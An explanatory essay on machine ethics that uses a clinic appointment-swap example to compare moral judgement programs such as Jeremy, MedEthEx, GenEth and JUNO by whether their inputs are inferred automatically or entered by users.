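# Where a software agent's moral judgements get their inputs: automatic inference of context compared with values entered by users

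## What a moral judgement model needs to know

A moral judgement model is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on an action, such as acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers in a field called machine ethics have built such programs since at least the 1990s. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such programs. Some programs compute a verdict from values that people type into a form, while others use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read a description written in ordinary prose.

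A moral judgement model can get an input in two ways. The software can infer it automatically from sensor data, text or records, or a user can supply it, in which case the model takes it as given. Both reach a software agent as data. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) counts anything that changes the data available to the agent as a sensor, whether it is a measuring device or a human at a keyboard. But the two kinds of input can differ a good deal in how often they are right and how easily anyone can check them.

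### A request for an earlier appointment

A clinic uses a software agent to schedule appointments. Ana, a patient in pain, writes to the agent to ask for an earlier appointment. She wants the slot tomorrow at nine, which belongs to another patient, Ben. Her own appointment is nine days after his. The agent could swap the two, and a moral judgement model has to judge whether that would be acceptable.

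The clinic's records give the agent quite a lot to work with:

- both appointment times, the date on which each patient booked, and any cancellation that would make a swap unnecessary
- the reason for the visit that each patient gave, with diagnoses and prescriptions
- a pain score that a nurse wrote down when Ana last came in
- the message in which the clinic confirmed Ben's slot
- the clinic's written rules on urgent cases

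Other facts are known only to the two patients, unless they have told someone:

- how bad Ana's pain is today, and what it keeps her from doing
- whether Ben is in pain as well and never mentioned it
- what Ben arranged around the appointment, such as unpaid leave or a lift from a relative
- whether Ben would resent the change or gladly agree to it

A clinician could add a view on medical urgency, which neither patient may be able to judge, but only Ana is in contact with the agent. Ben is an affected party, someone whose wellbeing or rights the action affects whether or not he uses the system. Slavkovik distinguishes moral decisions from ordinary ones by whether they must take into account other people's objectives, preferences and constraints as well as the decision-maker's. Slavkovik considers it generally unclear how an agent should obtain that information.

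### The facts, and which of them matter

A verdict on the swap depends on five inputs: the facts, the selection of the facts that matter, the size of each effect, the weights or principles, and the rule that yields a verdict. Philosophers and computer scientists have made similar distinctions. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows that a very large class of moral theories can be represented with two parameters, which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between identifying the relevant features, selecting a principle and deriving a verdict from it. The size of an effect is listed separately here because many programs need it as a number and because it is often the hardest input to find in a record.

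A moral judgement model first needs to know the context, meaning the facts that can make the same action right in one situation and wrong in another. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no moral questions. Some questions named only an action, such as killing, and others added a few words to it. On a scale from −1 (everyone answers no) to 1 (everyone answers yes), killing scored −0.9, killing people −1.0 and killing time 0.3. Helping scored 0.7, and helping a thief −0.7. When 234 people answered the same questions online, killing scored −0.7 and killing time 0.1.

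The team also reports a highly significant effect of context, but the test compared the absolute difference between two scores with zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so ordinary noise would also push it above zero. The size of the swings in the examples is stronger evidence. A score of −0.9 means that about 5% of the students said yes, and a score of 0.3 means about 65%.

Software can pick up the context of "kill time" from the wording. When Schramowski and colleagues computed moral scores from BERT, an older language model, "killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" scored 0.4. The clinic case is harder because the words "move Ben's appointment" are the same whether he wouldn't mind the change or would lose a day's pay.

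Context also includes the other available options. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is rude for a dinner guest to take the biggest piece of cake. Taking the medium piece is fine when the plate also holds a big and a small one, but rude once the big one has gone, even though the medium piece itself hasn't changed. Similarly, displacing Ben may be defensible when the book is full but hard to defend when a slot at ten is free, so an agent needs to check the rest of the book before judging the swap.

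The second input is a selection of the relevant facts, since most facts in a record have no bearing on the verdict. A morally relevant feature is a fact that counts for or against an action, and moral sensitivity is the ability to pick such features out of an unfiltered situation. Ana's pain is one such feature, and so is the clinic's confirmation to Ben, which is a kind of promise. Ben's address also matters, though it looks irrelevant at first, because he lives two hours away and has already paid for the train. Kierans and colleagues find that current approaches offer no general method for picking out these features, and that evaluations can therefore test only the ones their designers thought of.

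A model can miss relevant factors or include irrelevant ones. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of tests of moral reasoning in language models, has a separate grading category for identifying relevant factors. Under its guidelines, an answer should identify the key considerations and the conflicts between them, without emphasizing irrelevant factors or making unwarranted assumptions about background conditions or other people's motives. If an argument needs an assumption, the answer should state it. By that standard, an agent that took silence in Ben's file to mean he was comfortable would lose marks even if it guessed correctly.

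The agent also has to decide how far to trace the effects of a change. If Ben moves to a new slot, the patient who might have had it waits longer, and so on down the list. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that limited resources force a trade-off between breadth (the range of parties that count as morally relevant) and depth (the amount of inference needed to evaluate how they affect one another). For example, a scheduling agent might have to choose between considering two patients in detail and forty in outline.

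### How much better or worse for each person

The effect that matters most is often on wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes wellbeing as how well a person's life is going for that person, which can be assessed over a whole life or at a particular time. Ana's pain score is at best evidence about her wellbeing. To turn it into a wellbeing rating, someone has to decide what wellbeing consists of.

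Philosophers generally sort theories of wellbeing into three families, a division for which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they would ask Ana how much it hurts and for how long each day. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied, so they would ask Ben which of the two appointments he prefers and how strongly. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people regardless of their attitude to them, so they would ask whether Ana can still work or see her friends. The choice of theory affects who can answer. Only Ana can directly observe her pain, but an employer's records might show that she has missed two weeks of work.

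Surveys often ask how satisfied a person is with life as a whole, but this question does not settle which account of wellbeing is in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many researchers who measure contentment or life satisfaction assume some kind of hedonism. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues instead that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from a type of desire theory, one about a person's desires for their life overall. A clinic would have little use for the question, since a nine-day delay might well not change the answer.

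Even with a settled moral account, a model still has to measure the quantities involved. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, took the duration and intensity of an experience as the two central aspects of its value, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment ends a patient's pain at once and that Ana's pain is 3 on a ten-point scale. If she swaps appointments with Ben and is treated nine days sooner, she is spared 27 point-days of pain. If Ben's pain is 1, waiting nine more days adds 9 point-days, and the swap does more good than harm. If his pain is 5, the wait adds 45, and the swap does more harm than good. The model therefore needs to know whether Ben's pain is above or below 3, but the records don't include his pain level.

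Tolmeijer and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to programs that judge by consequences. Different measures can give different results. One such measure is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Even when every consequence has a value, adding the values together may be inappropriate. Ben's lost wages, for instance, have no obvious place on a pain scale.

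### Weights, duties and the verdict

The fourth input determines how the features and ratings affect the judgement. Most implemented systems use one or both of two approaches. A utilitarian judgement rates an action by its consequences for the wellbeing of everyone it affects, and the right action is the one with the best overall balance of good over bad.

A duty-based, or deontological, judgement depends on whether an action fits the moral rules or duties that apply, such as keeping promises and helping people in distress. Many versions treat these as prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in a given case.

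For the clinic, the utilitarian version needs a wellbeing estimate for each patient, and an error in its estimate of Ben's pain makes the total wrong too. The duty-based version needs to recognise that the clinic made Ben a promise and that Ana is in distress, and it needs a way to rank the two duties. It also needs some estimate of severity, because a duty to relieve severe pain is presumably stronger than a duty to relieve a mild ache. Kierans and colleagues observe that concern about harm does not by itself pick out a theory. A utilitarian adds up the harms to all parties, while a follower of Immanuel Kant refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Both could accept the same facts about Ana and Ben and still disagree about the swap.

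*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes one way a duty-based program might look. Its example is an agent in a world with a bridge, where a person in the water is a morally relevant fact. The agent uses default rules, which hold unless something defeats them, to derive an obligation from that fact. When it cannot meet all its obligations together, it follows an order of priority, which still has to be supplied or learned.

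The last input is the rule that turns the other inputs into an answer. It might select the option with the highest total, or forbid any option that breaks a duty. Some systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues return a plain yes or no, and others a grade between very ethical and very unethical. Several apply duties first and consider consequences only when the duties conflict. The choice of rule can change what the agent has to find out. If the clinic's rule forbids moving a confirmed patient without consent, the agent needs only a yes or no from Ben and does not have to estimate his pain.

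### A source for each input

Nothing requires the five inputs to come from the same place. Each can come from automatic inference or from a person, and the clinic could fill them like this:

| Input | The agent infers it | A person enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Reads both bookings and the confirmation sent to Ben | Ana reports how she feels today |
| Selection of relevant facts | Picks pain and the promise out of the file | The clinic lists the features to check |
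| Size of each effect | Estimates pain from notes and prescriptions | Ana and Ben each give a rating |
| Weights or principles | Learns them from earlier decisions by staff | The clinic ranks urgency against booking order |
| Rule for the verdict | Learns which cases staff approved | The designer sets a threshold or a veto |

If each of five inputs can be either inferred automatically or supplied by users, there are 32 combinations, and only two of them use the same source for every input. Existing systems mostly fall in between. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that most designers work top-down, writing the moral principles in advance for the program to apply. Such a robot may gather its facts through sensors while its principles come entirely from its designers. The reverse also occurs, since some prototypes need people to prepare the input data before the software can process it. In a little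 under 10% of the papers reviewed, the designers built a framework and left the choice of moral theory to whoever uses it.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025), an assessment of moral competence in language models, includes a survey form that shows people can supply these inputs separately. The form presents the case of Emma, a reviewer who must decide whether to criticise a product publicly and risk her relationship with the company that sent it. Respondents type in up to five morally relevant features and divide 100 points among them by importance. They also answer questions about the reasons attached to each feature, the moral conclusion, and what other information might be relevant. A designer could have a person answer any one of these questions and automate the rest.

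The values people enter can also change. A clinic manager, for example, might rank urgency and booking order differently as a patient. In *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Tag and colleagues (2020) use "context" for the circumstances of both the case and the person judging it. They cite earlier research in which people's moral judgements shifted with the professional role they had in mind, such as manager or engineer, soldier or medic, and they argue that AI systems should allow for such shifts. Their own online study collected opinions about such technology from 82 participants and did not test a working system.

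It also matters who supplies the value. Ana can rate her own pain better than she can rate Ben's. If the form asks how much the swap would inconvenience the other patient and she types "not much", the user-supplied value is only her guess about a man she may never have met.

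## Judgements computed from values that people enter

In the simplest arrangement, the user enters every estimate and the software only does the calculation. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two such programs. Jeremy adds up pleasure and displeasure, and MedEthEx, a medical advisor, balances duties against each other. The team started with advisors partly because an advisor can prompt a person for the information that an ethical judgement needs.

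### Adding up pleasure and displeasure

Jeremy applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure, and counts everyone's equally. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks a rough estimate of the effect and of its likelihood. "Very pleasurable" counts as 2, "somewhat pleasurable" as 1, a neutral effect as 0, and the two grades of displeasure as −1 and −2. "Very likely" counts as 0.8, "somewhat likely" as 0.5 and "not very likely" as 0.2.

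The user repeats this for every affected person and every action under consideration. For each action, Jeremy multiplies the two values for each person and adds the products. It then displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose the user thinks an earlier appointment is very likely to end Ana's pain and rates that as very pleasurable. The entry for Ana is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Ben is very likely to find the delay somewhat displeasurable, which is worth −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. The swap scores 0.8. Leaving both appointments alone changes nothing for either patient and scores 0, so Jeremy recommends the swap. If the user lowers Ana's relief to "somewhat pleasurable", the two values cancel out and Jeremy displays both actions as equally correct.

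This form has no field for duration, so an hour of relief counts as much as a week of it. The full algorithm for the theory does include duration:

total net pleasure = sum over all affected people of (intensity × duration × probability)

To apply it to the clinic case, suppose Ana's pain would last three more days without treatment, and treatment has a 0.8 probability of ending it. The delay is certain to make Ben somewhat uncomfortable for three days.

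| Intensity entered for Ana's relief | Ana | Ben | Total for the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 3 × 1 = −3 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 1 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | −1 × 3 × 1 = −3 | −0.6 |

Changing the intensity by one step on the five-point scale reverses the verdict. The break-even intensity is 1.25, which isn't on the scale, so the user has to round up or down. An error about duration can also reverse the verdict. If the intensity of Ana's relief is 2, the verdict goes against the swap when the relief lasts less than about 1.9 days.

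A coarse scale also limits how much any one person can affect the total. On Jeremy's form, nobody can add or subtract more than 1.6, whether the displeasure is a bad toothache or an agonising illness. If the swap also delayed two more patients, and each was very likely to be somewhat displeased, the three losses would total 2.4 and outweigh Ana's relief, however severe her pain is.

Users also have to decide what zero means. In the tie above, the user scored the present bookings at 0, as the baseline. Another user might enter Ana's continued pain as a displeasure under "leave the bookings alone" and her relief as a pleasure under "swap". Leaving the bookings alone then scores −0.8 and the swap scores 0. Counting the same pain twice breaks the tie.

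Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal program of this kind could follow the theory at least as well as people do, and perhaps better, provided it had the same data a person would need. It would calculate strictly and impartially, and consider every possible action. Jeremy adds its users' ratings impartially, but a user who is fond of Ana can rate her relief too high. It also compares only the actions the user enters, so it will not consider a free slot at ten o'clock unless someone types it in.

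### Balancing duties in MedEthEx

The team moved on from Jeremy because of its moral theory, hedonistic utilitarianism, and not because of its form. They require a moral theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think hedonistic utilitarianism fails only the last requirement, since it can permit killing one person to save five.

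Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose theory has seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Because the theory separates doing good from avoiding harm, it can treat harming someone as worse than failing to help. When duties conflict, though, Ross offers only intuition as a guide. Anderson and colleagues object that this would let people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

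MedEthEx provides a decision procedure for one type of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involves three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

Each action gets a level for each duty. For avoiding harm, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. For doing good, +2 means the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 means the other action would have done so. Autonomy has only three levels here. Trying again scores −1, and accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

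A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear. Health workers answer questions about the case, and an interface that draws on ethicists' knowledge converts their answers into levels. The team combined intensity, duration and the number of people affected into each level, so a single figure such as +2 covers part of the calculation that the full utilitarian formula spreads over several fields.

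The program learned from four cases how to balance the duties. The team took the correct answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from its own ethicist. The three numbers in each cell are the levels for harm, benefit and autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for an infection that would probably kill him, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
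| Medication that could only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because of what the doctor takes to be depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

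The learning method, inductive logic programming, looks for a logical rule that is true of every correct example and false of every incorrect one. The team made the incorrect examples by switching the two actions in each case. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the levels of one from the levels of the other. Under the rule it learned, an action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

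- it leads by 3 or more on autonomy
- it leads by 1 or more on harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy
- it leads by 3 or more on benefit and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy
- it trails by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy

In the chemotherapy case, subtracting the levels for accepting from those for trying again gives 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The condition about harm holds because the harm difference is more than 1 and the autonomy difference is −2. Reversing the subtraction gives −2, −2 and 2, and none of the four conditions holds. The program therefore recommends trying again.

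Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues see this as support for Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. They also point out that four examples were enough to settle all 18 possible cases of the dilemma.

The 18 cases cover every combination of three degrees of harm, three degrees of lost benefit, and refusals that are or aren't fully autonomous. Under the rule, the worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the worker should accept only the two with no harm and at most a modest loss of benefit, and try again with the remaining seven. Changing only the autonomy entry therefore changes the verdict for seven of the nine combinations of harm and lost benefit. In the antibiotic case,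 for example, if the worker decided that the man's religious belief was an irrational fear, autonomy would drop from +2 to +1 and the program would recommend trying again.

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues rejected it as too limited to express how the duties relate, and two of their training cases show why. Suppose the weights are h for harm, b for benefit and a for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again leads by 4 on harm and 4 on benefit, and accepting leads by 3 on autonomy, so accepting wins only if 3a is greater than 4h + 4b. In the chemotherapy case, trying again wins only if 2h + 2b is greater than 2a, or equivalently if 4h + 4b is greater than 4a. No positive value of a satisfies both conditions. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce that when full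 autonomy adds only one point.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to building on intuitions at all, because intuitions can conflict. They propose deriving principles from the formal conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and they claim that this also gives a better account of when to respect autonomy. Anderson and colleagues concede part of this objection, since their method can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree about the cases. They suggest that an advisor hand unresolved dilemmas back to the user.

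### Letting an ethicist name the features

MedEthEx cannot judge the swap between Ana and Ben. Its designers chose the duties and scales in advance, so users cannot enter a second patient or a promise. GenEth, a later program, starts without any features, scales or duties. An ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions, enters a case, marks the right action and names the feature that makes it right.

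In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a system that reminds patients to take medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a doctor, when a patient refuses. An ethicist begins with a case in which skipping the dose would harm the patient, so notifying is right. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature, and the GenEth program infers a duty to minimise it.

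The ethicist then enters a case in which the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. The relevant feature is benefit. Because the right action has less of it, GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist has to reject. With a duty to maximise benefit instead, no recorded feature favours leaving the patient alone, so the program prompts for another and the ethicist enters respect for autonomy.

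GenEth also checks for contradictions, which are cases with the same numbers but different answers. A person then has to work out how the cases differ. In one contradiction, a dose with a considerable benefit had the same numbers as one with a small benefit, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit. In another, a patient who gave no reply had the same numbers as one who had declined, so the ethicist added a feature for interaction. Similarly, a clinic manager might start with pain and broken promises as features, and think of travel costs only when two swaps with the same numbers turned out to deserve different verdicts.

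In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) compared the program's principles with five ethicists' answers to 28 questions from four domains, including search and rescue and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The figure is somewhat inflated because 60% of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the rate is 95 of 112, or about 85%. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx handles. The team had chosen medicine partly because bioethicists agree more than other ethicists do.

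A GenEth principle does not include probability and time, which enter the full utilitarian formula directly. Anderson and Anderson leave them to whatever part of a system estimates the current level of each feature. A robot that follows the MedEthEx principle is one example of how this can work. A doctor enters the time a dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and the number of hours that harm would take to develop. Without further input from the doctor, the robot raises the duty levels as the hours pass, until the principle favours a reminder or, if the patient ignores the reminder, a message to the overseer.

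### Setting the standard in advance

Jeremy and MedEthEx keep their moral principles fixed and need new estimates for each case. Software can instead let a user state a moral standard once, then apply it to facts it collects itself.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose, but did not build, a program of this type. They argue that people often know what they value and still choose badly because they lack time or information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where a particular bin's contents go. A shopper who cares about hens may choose eggs by the picture on the box.

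Giubilini and Savulescu propose an advisor that would take in the user's values, gather the relevant information and recommend the option that best fits those values. It could also rank the other options by how well they fit. They cite a simple existing example, a phone app from the Humane Eating Project that finds restaurants serving vegan food, vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

The "ideal observer" in Giubilini and Savulescu's title comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined a judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. A real program cannot look up every fact, so Giubilini and Savulescu use the user's values to determine which facts are relevant. An advisor would look up how a restaurant gets its meat for someone who cares about animals, and what the waiters earn for someone who cares about fair pay. The user therefore determines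 which facts the program considers, as well as supplying the weights.

The advice is conditional because users differ. Giubilini and Savulescu say any recommendation could take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A strict utilitarian's advisor would use only expected utility, while someone else's might weigh it against religious rules. At the clinic, a manager could enter a rule once, such as that urgent pain comes before booking order, and the agent could apply it to every request. Ana and Ben might each have entered something else. The proposal lets users share an advisor with a partner or close friends so that it considers their values too, but two strangers on a waiting list are unlikely to have done that.

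Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, let users choose a whole moral theory. They object that a machine with a single built-in theory inevitably acts against the moral views of people who hold another. In their example, an obese owner asks a robot for another batch of chocolate muffins. An egoist robot bakes them because the owner will enjoy them, and a utilitarian robot refuses because of the health costs to society.

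Rautenbach and Keet estimate that storing one person's individual moral views could take gigabytes of data. They instead propose Genet, a three-layer model for writing down a moral theory in a format that software can read. A theory in this format takes a few kilobytes, and an agent can switch between theories. They modelled four theories and worked out by argument what each implies for a train with failed brakes. Five people are on the track ahead, and a track-management system can divert the train to a side track, where it will kill one worker.

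| Theory | Whose interests count | Principle | Divert the train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Humans | Satisfy everyone's preferences | Yes |
| Egoism | Humans | Satisfy the agent's own preferences | Yes |
| Divine command theory | All life | The Ten Commandments | No |
| Kantianism | Humans | The categorical imperative | No |

The facts are the same in every row, so the user's choice of theory determines whether the worker dies. The example also shows how a user might adjust a theory. Egoism is a theory about individuals, but the system acts for a transport company, so Rautenbach and Keet redefined self-interest as a mix of social welfare, environmental protection and profit. Under that definition, the company should divert the train, partly because headlines about one death would damage it less than headlines about five.

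Even when a user picks a moral theory by name, the programmer who encodes it has to interpret it. Rautenbach and Keet reason that diverting the train treats the worker as a mere means to saving the five, which a Kantian forbids. This is disputable because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the worker's death isn't what saves them. Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge a similar dispute about the commandment against killing, because someone who lets five people die might also be responsible for their deaths. A user who selects "Kantianism" from a menu gets one programmer's reading of Kant and may not know there are others.

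### Users who choose badly or have no basis for choosing

An obvious objection to letting users set the standard is that many people have no moral theory, at least not one they consciously endorse, and some have never heard the words "utilitarian" or "Kantian". Giubilini and Savulescu accept this. Other users may know exactly what they want but want something bad, and the advisor would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint.

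Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could ask people without a moral theory about particular situations and work out a set of rules from their answers. They cite the work of Anderson and colleagues as a model. But MedEthEx learned from cases in which the answers reflected a consensus among ethicists, and an ordinary user's answers may well be inconsistent. A check for contradictions like the one in GenEth could reveal the inconsistencies, but the user would then have to resolve them, which is difficult for someone who was unsure to begin with.

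Alternatively, experts could prepare ready-made versions of the advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic one for people who want to live as good Catholics but don't know what their faith requires in a particular situation. This would probably help people who are already committed to a moral view but unsure how to apply it. It does little for someone with no reason to prefer the Catholic version to the utilitarian one.

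To guard against bad choices, they propose moral filters that a panel of experts would set and no user could switch off. The advisor might, for example, never recommend killing or stealing. They admit that either is occasionally justified, as when someone steals to save a person from starvation, but reply that such cases are very rare and that users, once told about the limitation, would be no worse off than without an advisor.

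But the filters catch only extreme cases. Suppose Ana's standard is that her own comfort comes first. Giubilini and Savulescu say that the advisor would be impartial unless the user told it otherwise, and that it could serve egoistic goals. An advisor with Ana's standard would recommend asking for Ben's slot however much pain he was in, and asking would break no rule against killing or stealing.

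Giubilini and Savulescu also expect users to revise their standards after seeing the advice those standards produce. A person who enters a strictly utilitarian standard may be advised to give half their income to charity. They might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium, and the method behind MedEthEx also relies on it. But this process depends on the user disliking some of the advice. Someone with a selfish standard will mostly get advice they are happy with, and has little reason to reconsider. Giubilini and Savulescu also concede that users would assess the advice by the same standards that produced it.

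Anderson and Anderson avoid the objection by arguing that a consensus of ethicists, rather than users, should determine the principles. They also think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Rautenbach and Keet would presumably reply that this again imposes one standard on people who reject it, since they argue that anyone affected by a machine's moral actions deserves to have their views considered.

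Their own examples fall short of this. The track-management system reasons on behalf of the transport company, and nobody consults the worker on the side track. In another example, a care robot reasons on behalf of Mia, an alcoholic who asks it for more drinks. At the clinic, Ana, Ben and the manager could each choose a different theory. Someone would then have to decide whose choice applies to the swap, and using any of the three theories to decide would favour the person who picked it.

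## Detecting context with logical rules

Jeremy and MedEthEx need a person to describe every case. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) have people do most of that work in advance by writing logical rules. A program called JUNO uses these rules to work out what kind of situation it is in and which moral settings apply. The paper defines a situation as a particular problem with its own time, place and people, and a context as a group of similar situations that call for the same settings.

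### From predicates to a verdict

JUNO receives its information as predicates, which are statements in logical form such as "night" or "fire". The ones it currently holds to be true are its beliefs. Its moral settings, or ethical encoding, include the system's goals, a record of who gains or loses from what, and a utility for each consequence (a number for how good or bad it is). Each context has a guard formula, which is a logical test such as "night and awake", and a list of changes to the encoding. One cycle works like this:

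1. The surrounding system sends JUNO the predicates that hold at the moment, and JUNO drops any earlier ones that no longer hold.
2. Inference rules add further beliefs that follow from these.
3. JUNO returns to a default encoding, tests every guard formula against its beliefs, and makes the changes for each context whose formula is true.
4. A separate reasoner, HERA, determines which actions are permissible under the updated encoding.
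5. JUNO carries out a permissible action, or does nothing if there isn't one.

One of the team's examples is an energy-saving agent that checks a house every ten minutes. Having the lights off has a utility of 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening, and 0 at night, when people don't need to see. If a light is on, the agent adds up the utilities that would result from switching it off. If the total is above 0, the agent switches the light off.

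| Context | Electricity saved | Loss of visibility | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0 (daylight remains) | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 (nobody needs to see) | 1 | Switch off |

The utilities are the same for day and evening, even though switching off a lamp in daylight doesn't make it harder to see, and they change at night, even though evening is just as dark. Someone reading in bed at midnight would lose the light, because the guard formula tests only whether it is night. A larger example uses the formula "night and awake" instead, and gives being able to see a positive utility in that context.

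The agent in that larger example can also switch on a games console, which keeps noisy children quiet. If a parent wants to watch television, a utilitarian version of the agent switches the console on. A Kantian version refuses, because that would use the children merely as a means to the parent's goal. But it switches the console on if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, since the children benefit from the presents. The Kantian version's decisions differ because of one setting that the team entered by hand, under which wrapping presents affects the children positively but watching television does not.

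As Lindner and Bentzen (2018) explain in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, users of HERA, an existing software library, must first supply a causal model of the situation. HERA then checks moral principles, written as logical formulas, against this model. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that a person has to build these models and that an agent cannot revise them when it meets a new context. JUNO only partly answers this objection. A context can change utilities, goals, background facts and who benefits from what, but the list of actions, the possible consequences, the affected parties and the causal links stay as people wrote them.

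### What the team verified

The JUNO team used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and looks for one that breaks a stated property. The check covered every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change. The team checked that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house, and this held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. If a user's new settings had broken this property, the model checker would have returned a specific situation in which the agent failed to evacuate.

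The design of the cycle also guarantees that, apart from doing nothing, JUNO performs only actions that HERA has classed as permissible, and that if a context specifies a utility, HERA uses it whenever the context applies.

These guarantees are strong, but they are all conditional on the agent's beliefs. If the smoke detector is broken, JUNO never acquires the belief "fire", so the property still holds even if the house burns down with everyone inside.

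People can also write a rule that doesn't do what they meant. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a version of the smart home that would not evacuate people in the dark. Its reasoner used the principle of double effect, which forbids an action if a bad consequence is the means to a good one, even when the good outweighs the bad. The designers gave the lights being on a utility of −1, for the electricity, and people being safe a utility of 10. At night, people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the reasoner ruled out the evacuation even though its net utility was 9.

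Dennis and Fisher could trace the failure to a single entry. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then no longer count as bad, and electricity use would not be a means of escape. This would also remove a second violation in the simplified model they print, where the lights being on is an intended consequence and the principle forbids intending anything bad.

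But an error that is easy to trace may still be hard to spot in advance. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem, so it is not enough to get approval from the people whose values the model represents. The original JUNO paper left the example out, partly because its authors couldn't agree on how to fix it.

### Where the predicates come from

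JUNO deduces a context from predicates but does not produce them. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues assume that something outside the agent has already assembled them. This assumption is common. Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed earlier systems in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to turn evidence into logical form or relied on an "oracle" that supplied the facts ready-made. For example, the designers of a program for controlling autonomous weapons assumed that it could identify targets accurately and wrote the necessary information into their test scenarios.

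One system in the review did use cues from its surroundings. It monitored conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, which can make facial expressions hard to read, and converted signs such as raised voices into logical statements. Broken promises and lost wages have no signal as obvious as a raised voice. Dennis and Fisher propose a separate evidence module for each moral feature, with all the modules feeding a single reasoner. Developers could then verify the reasoner separately from the accuracy of the evidence, but would still have to build each module.

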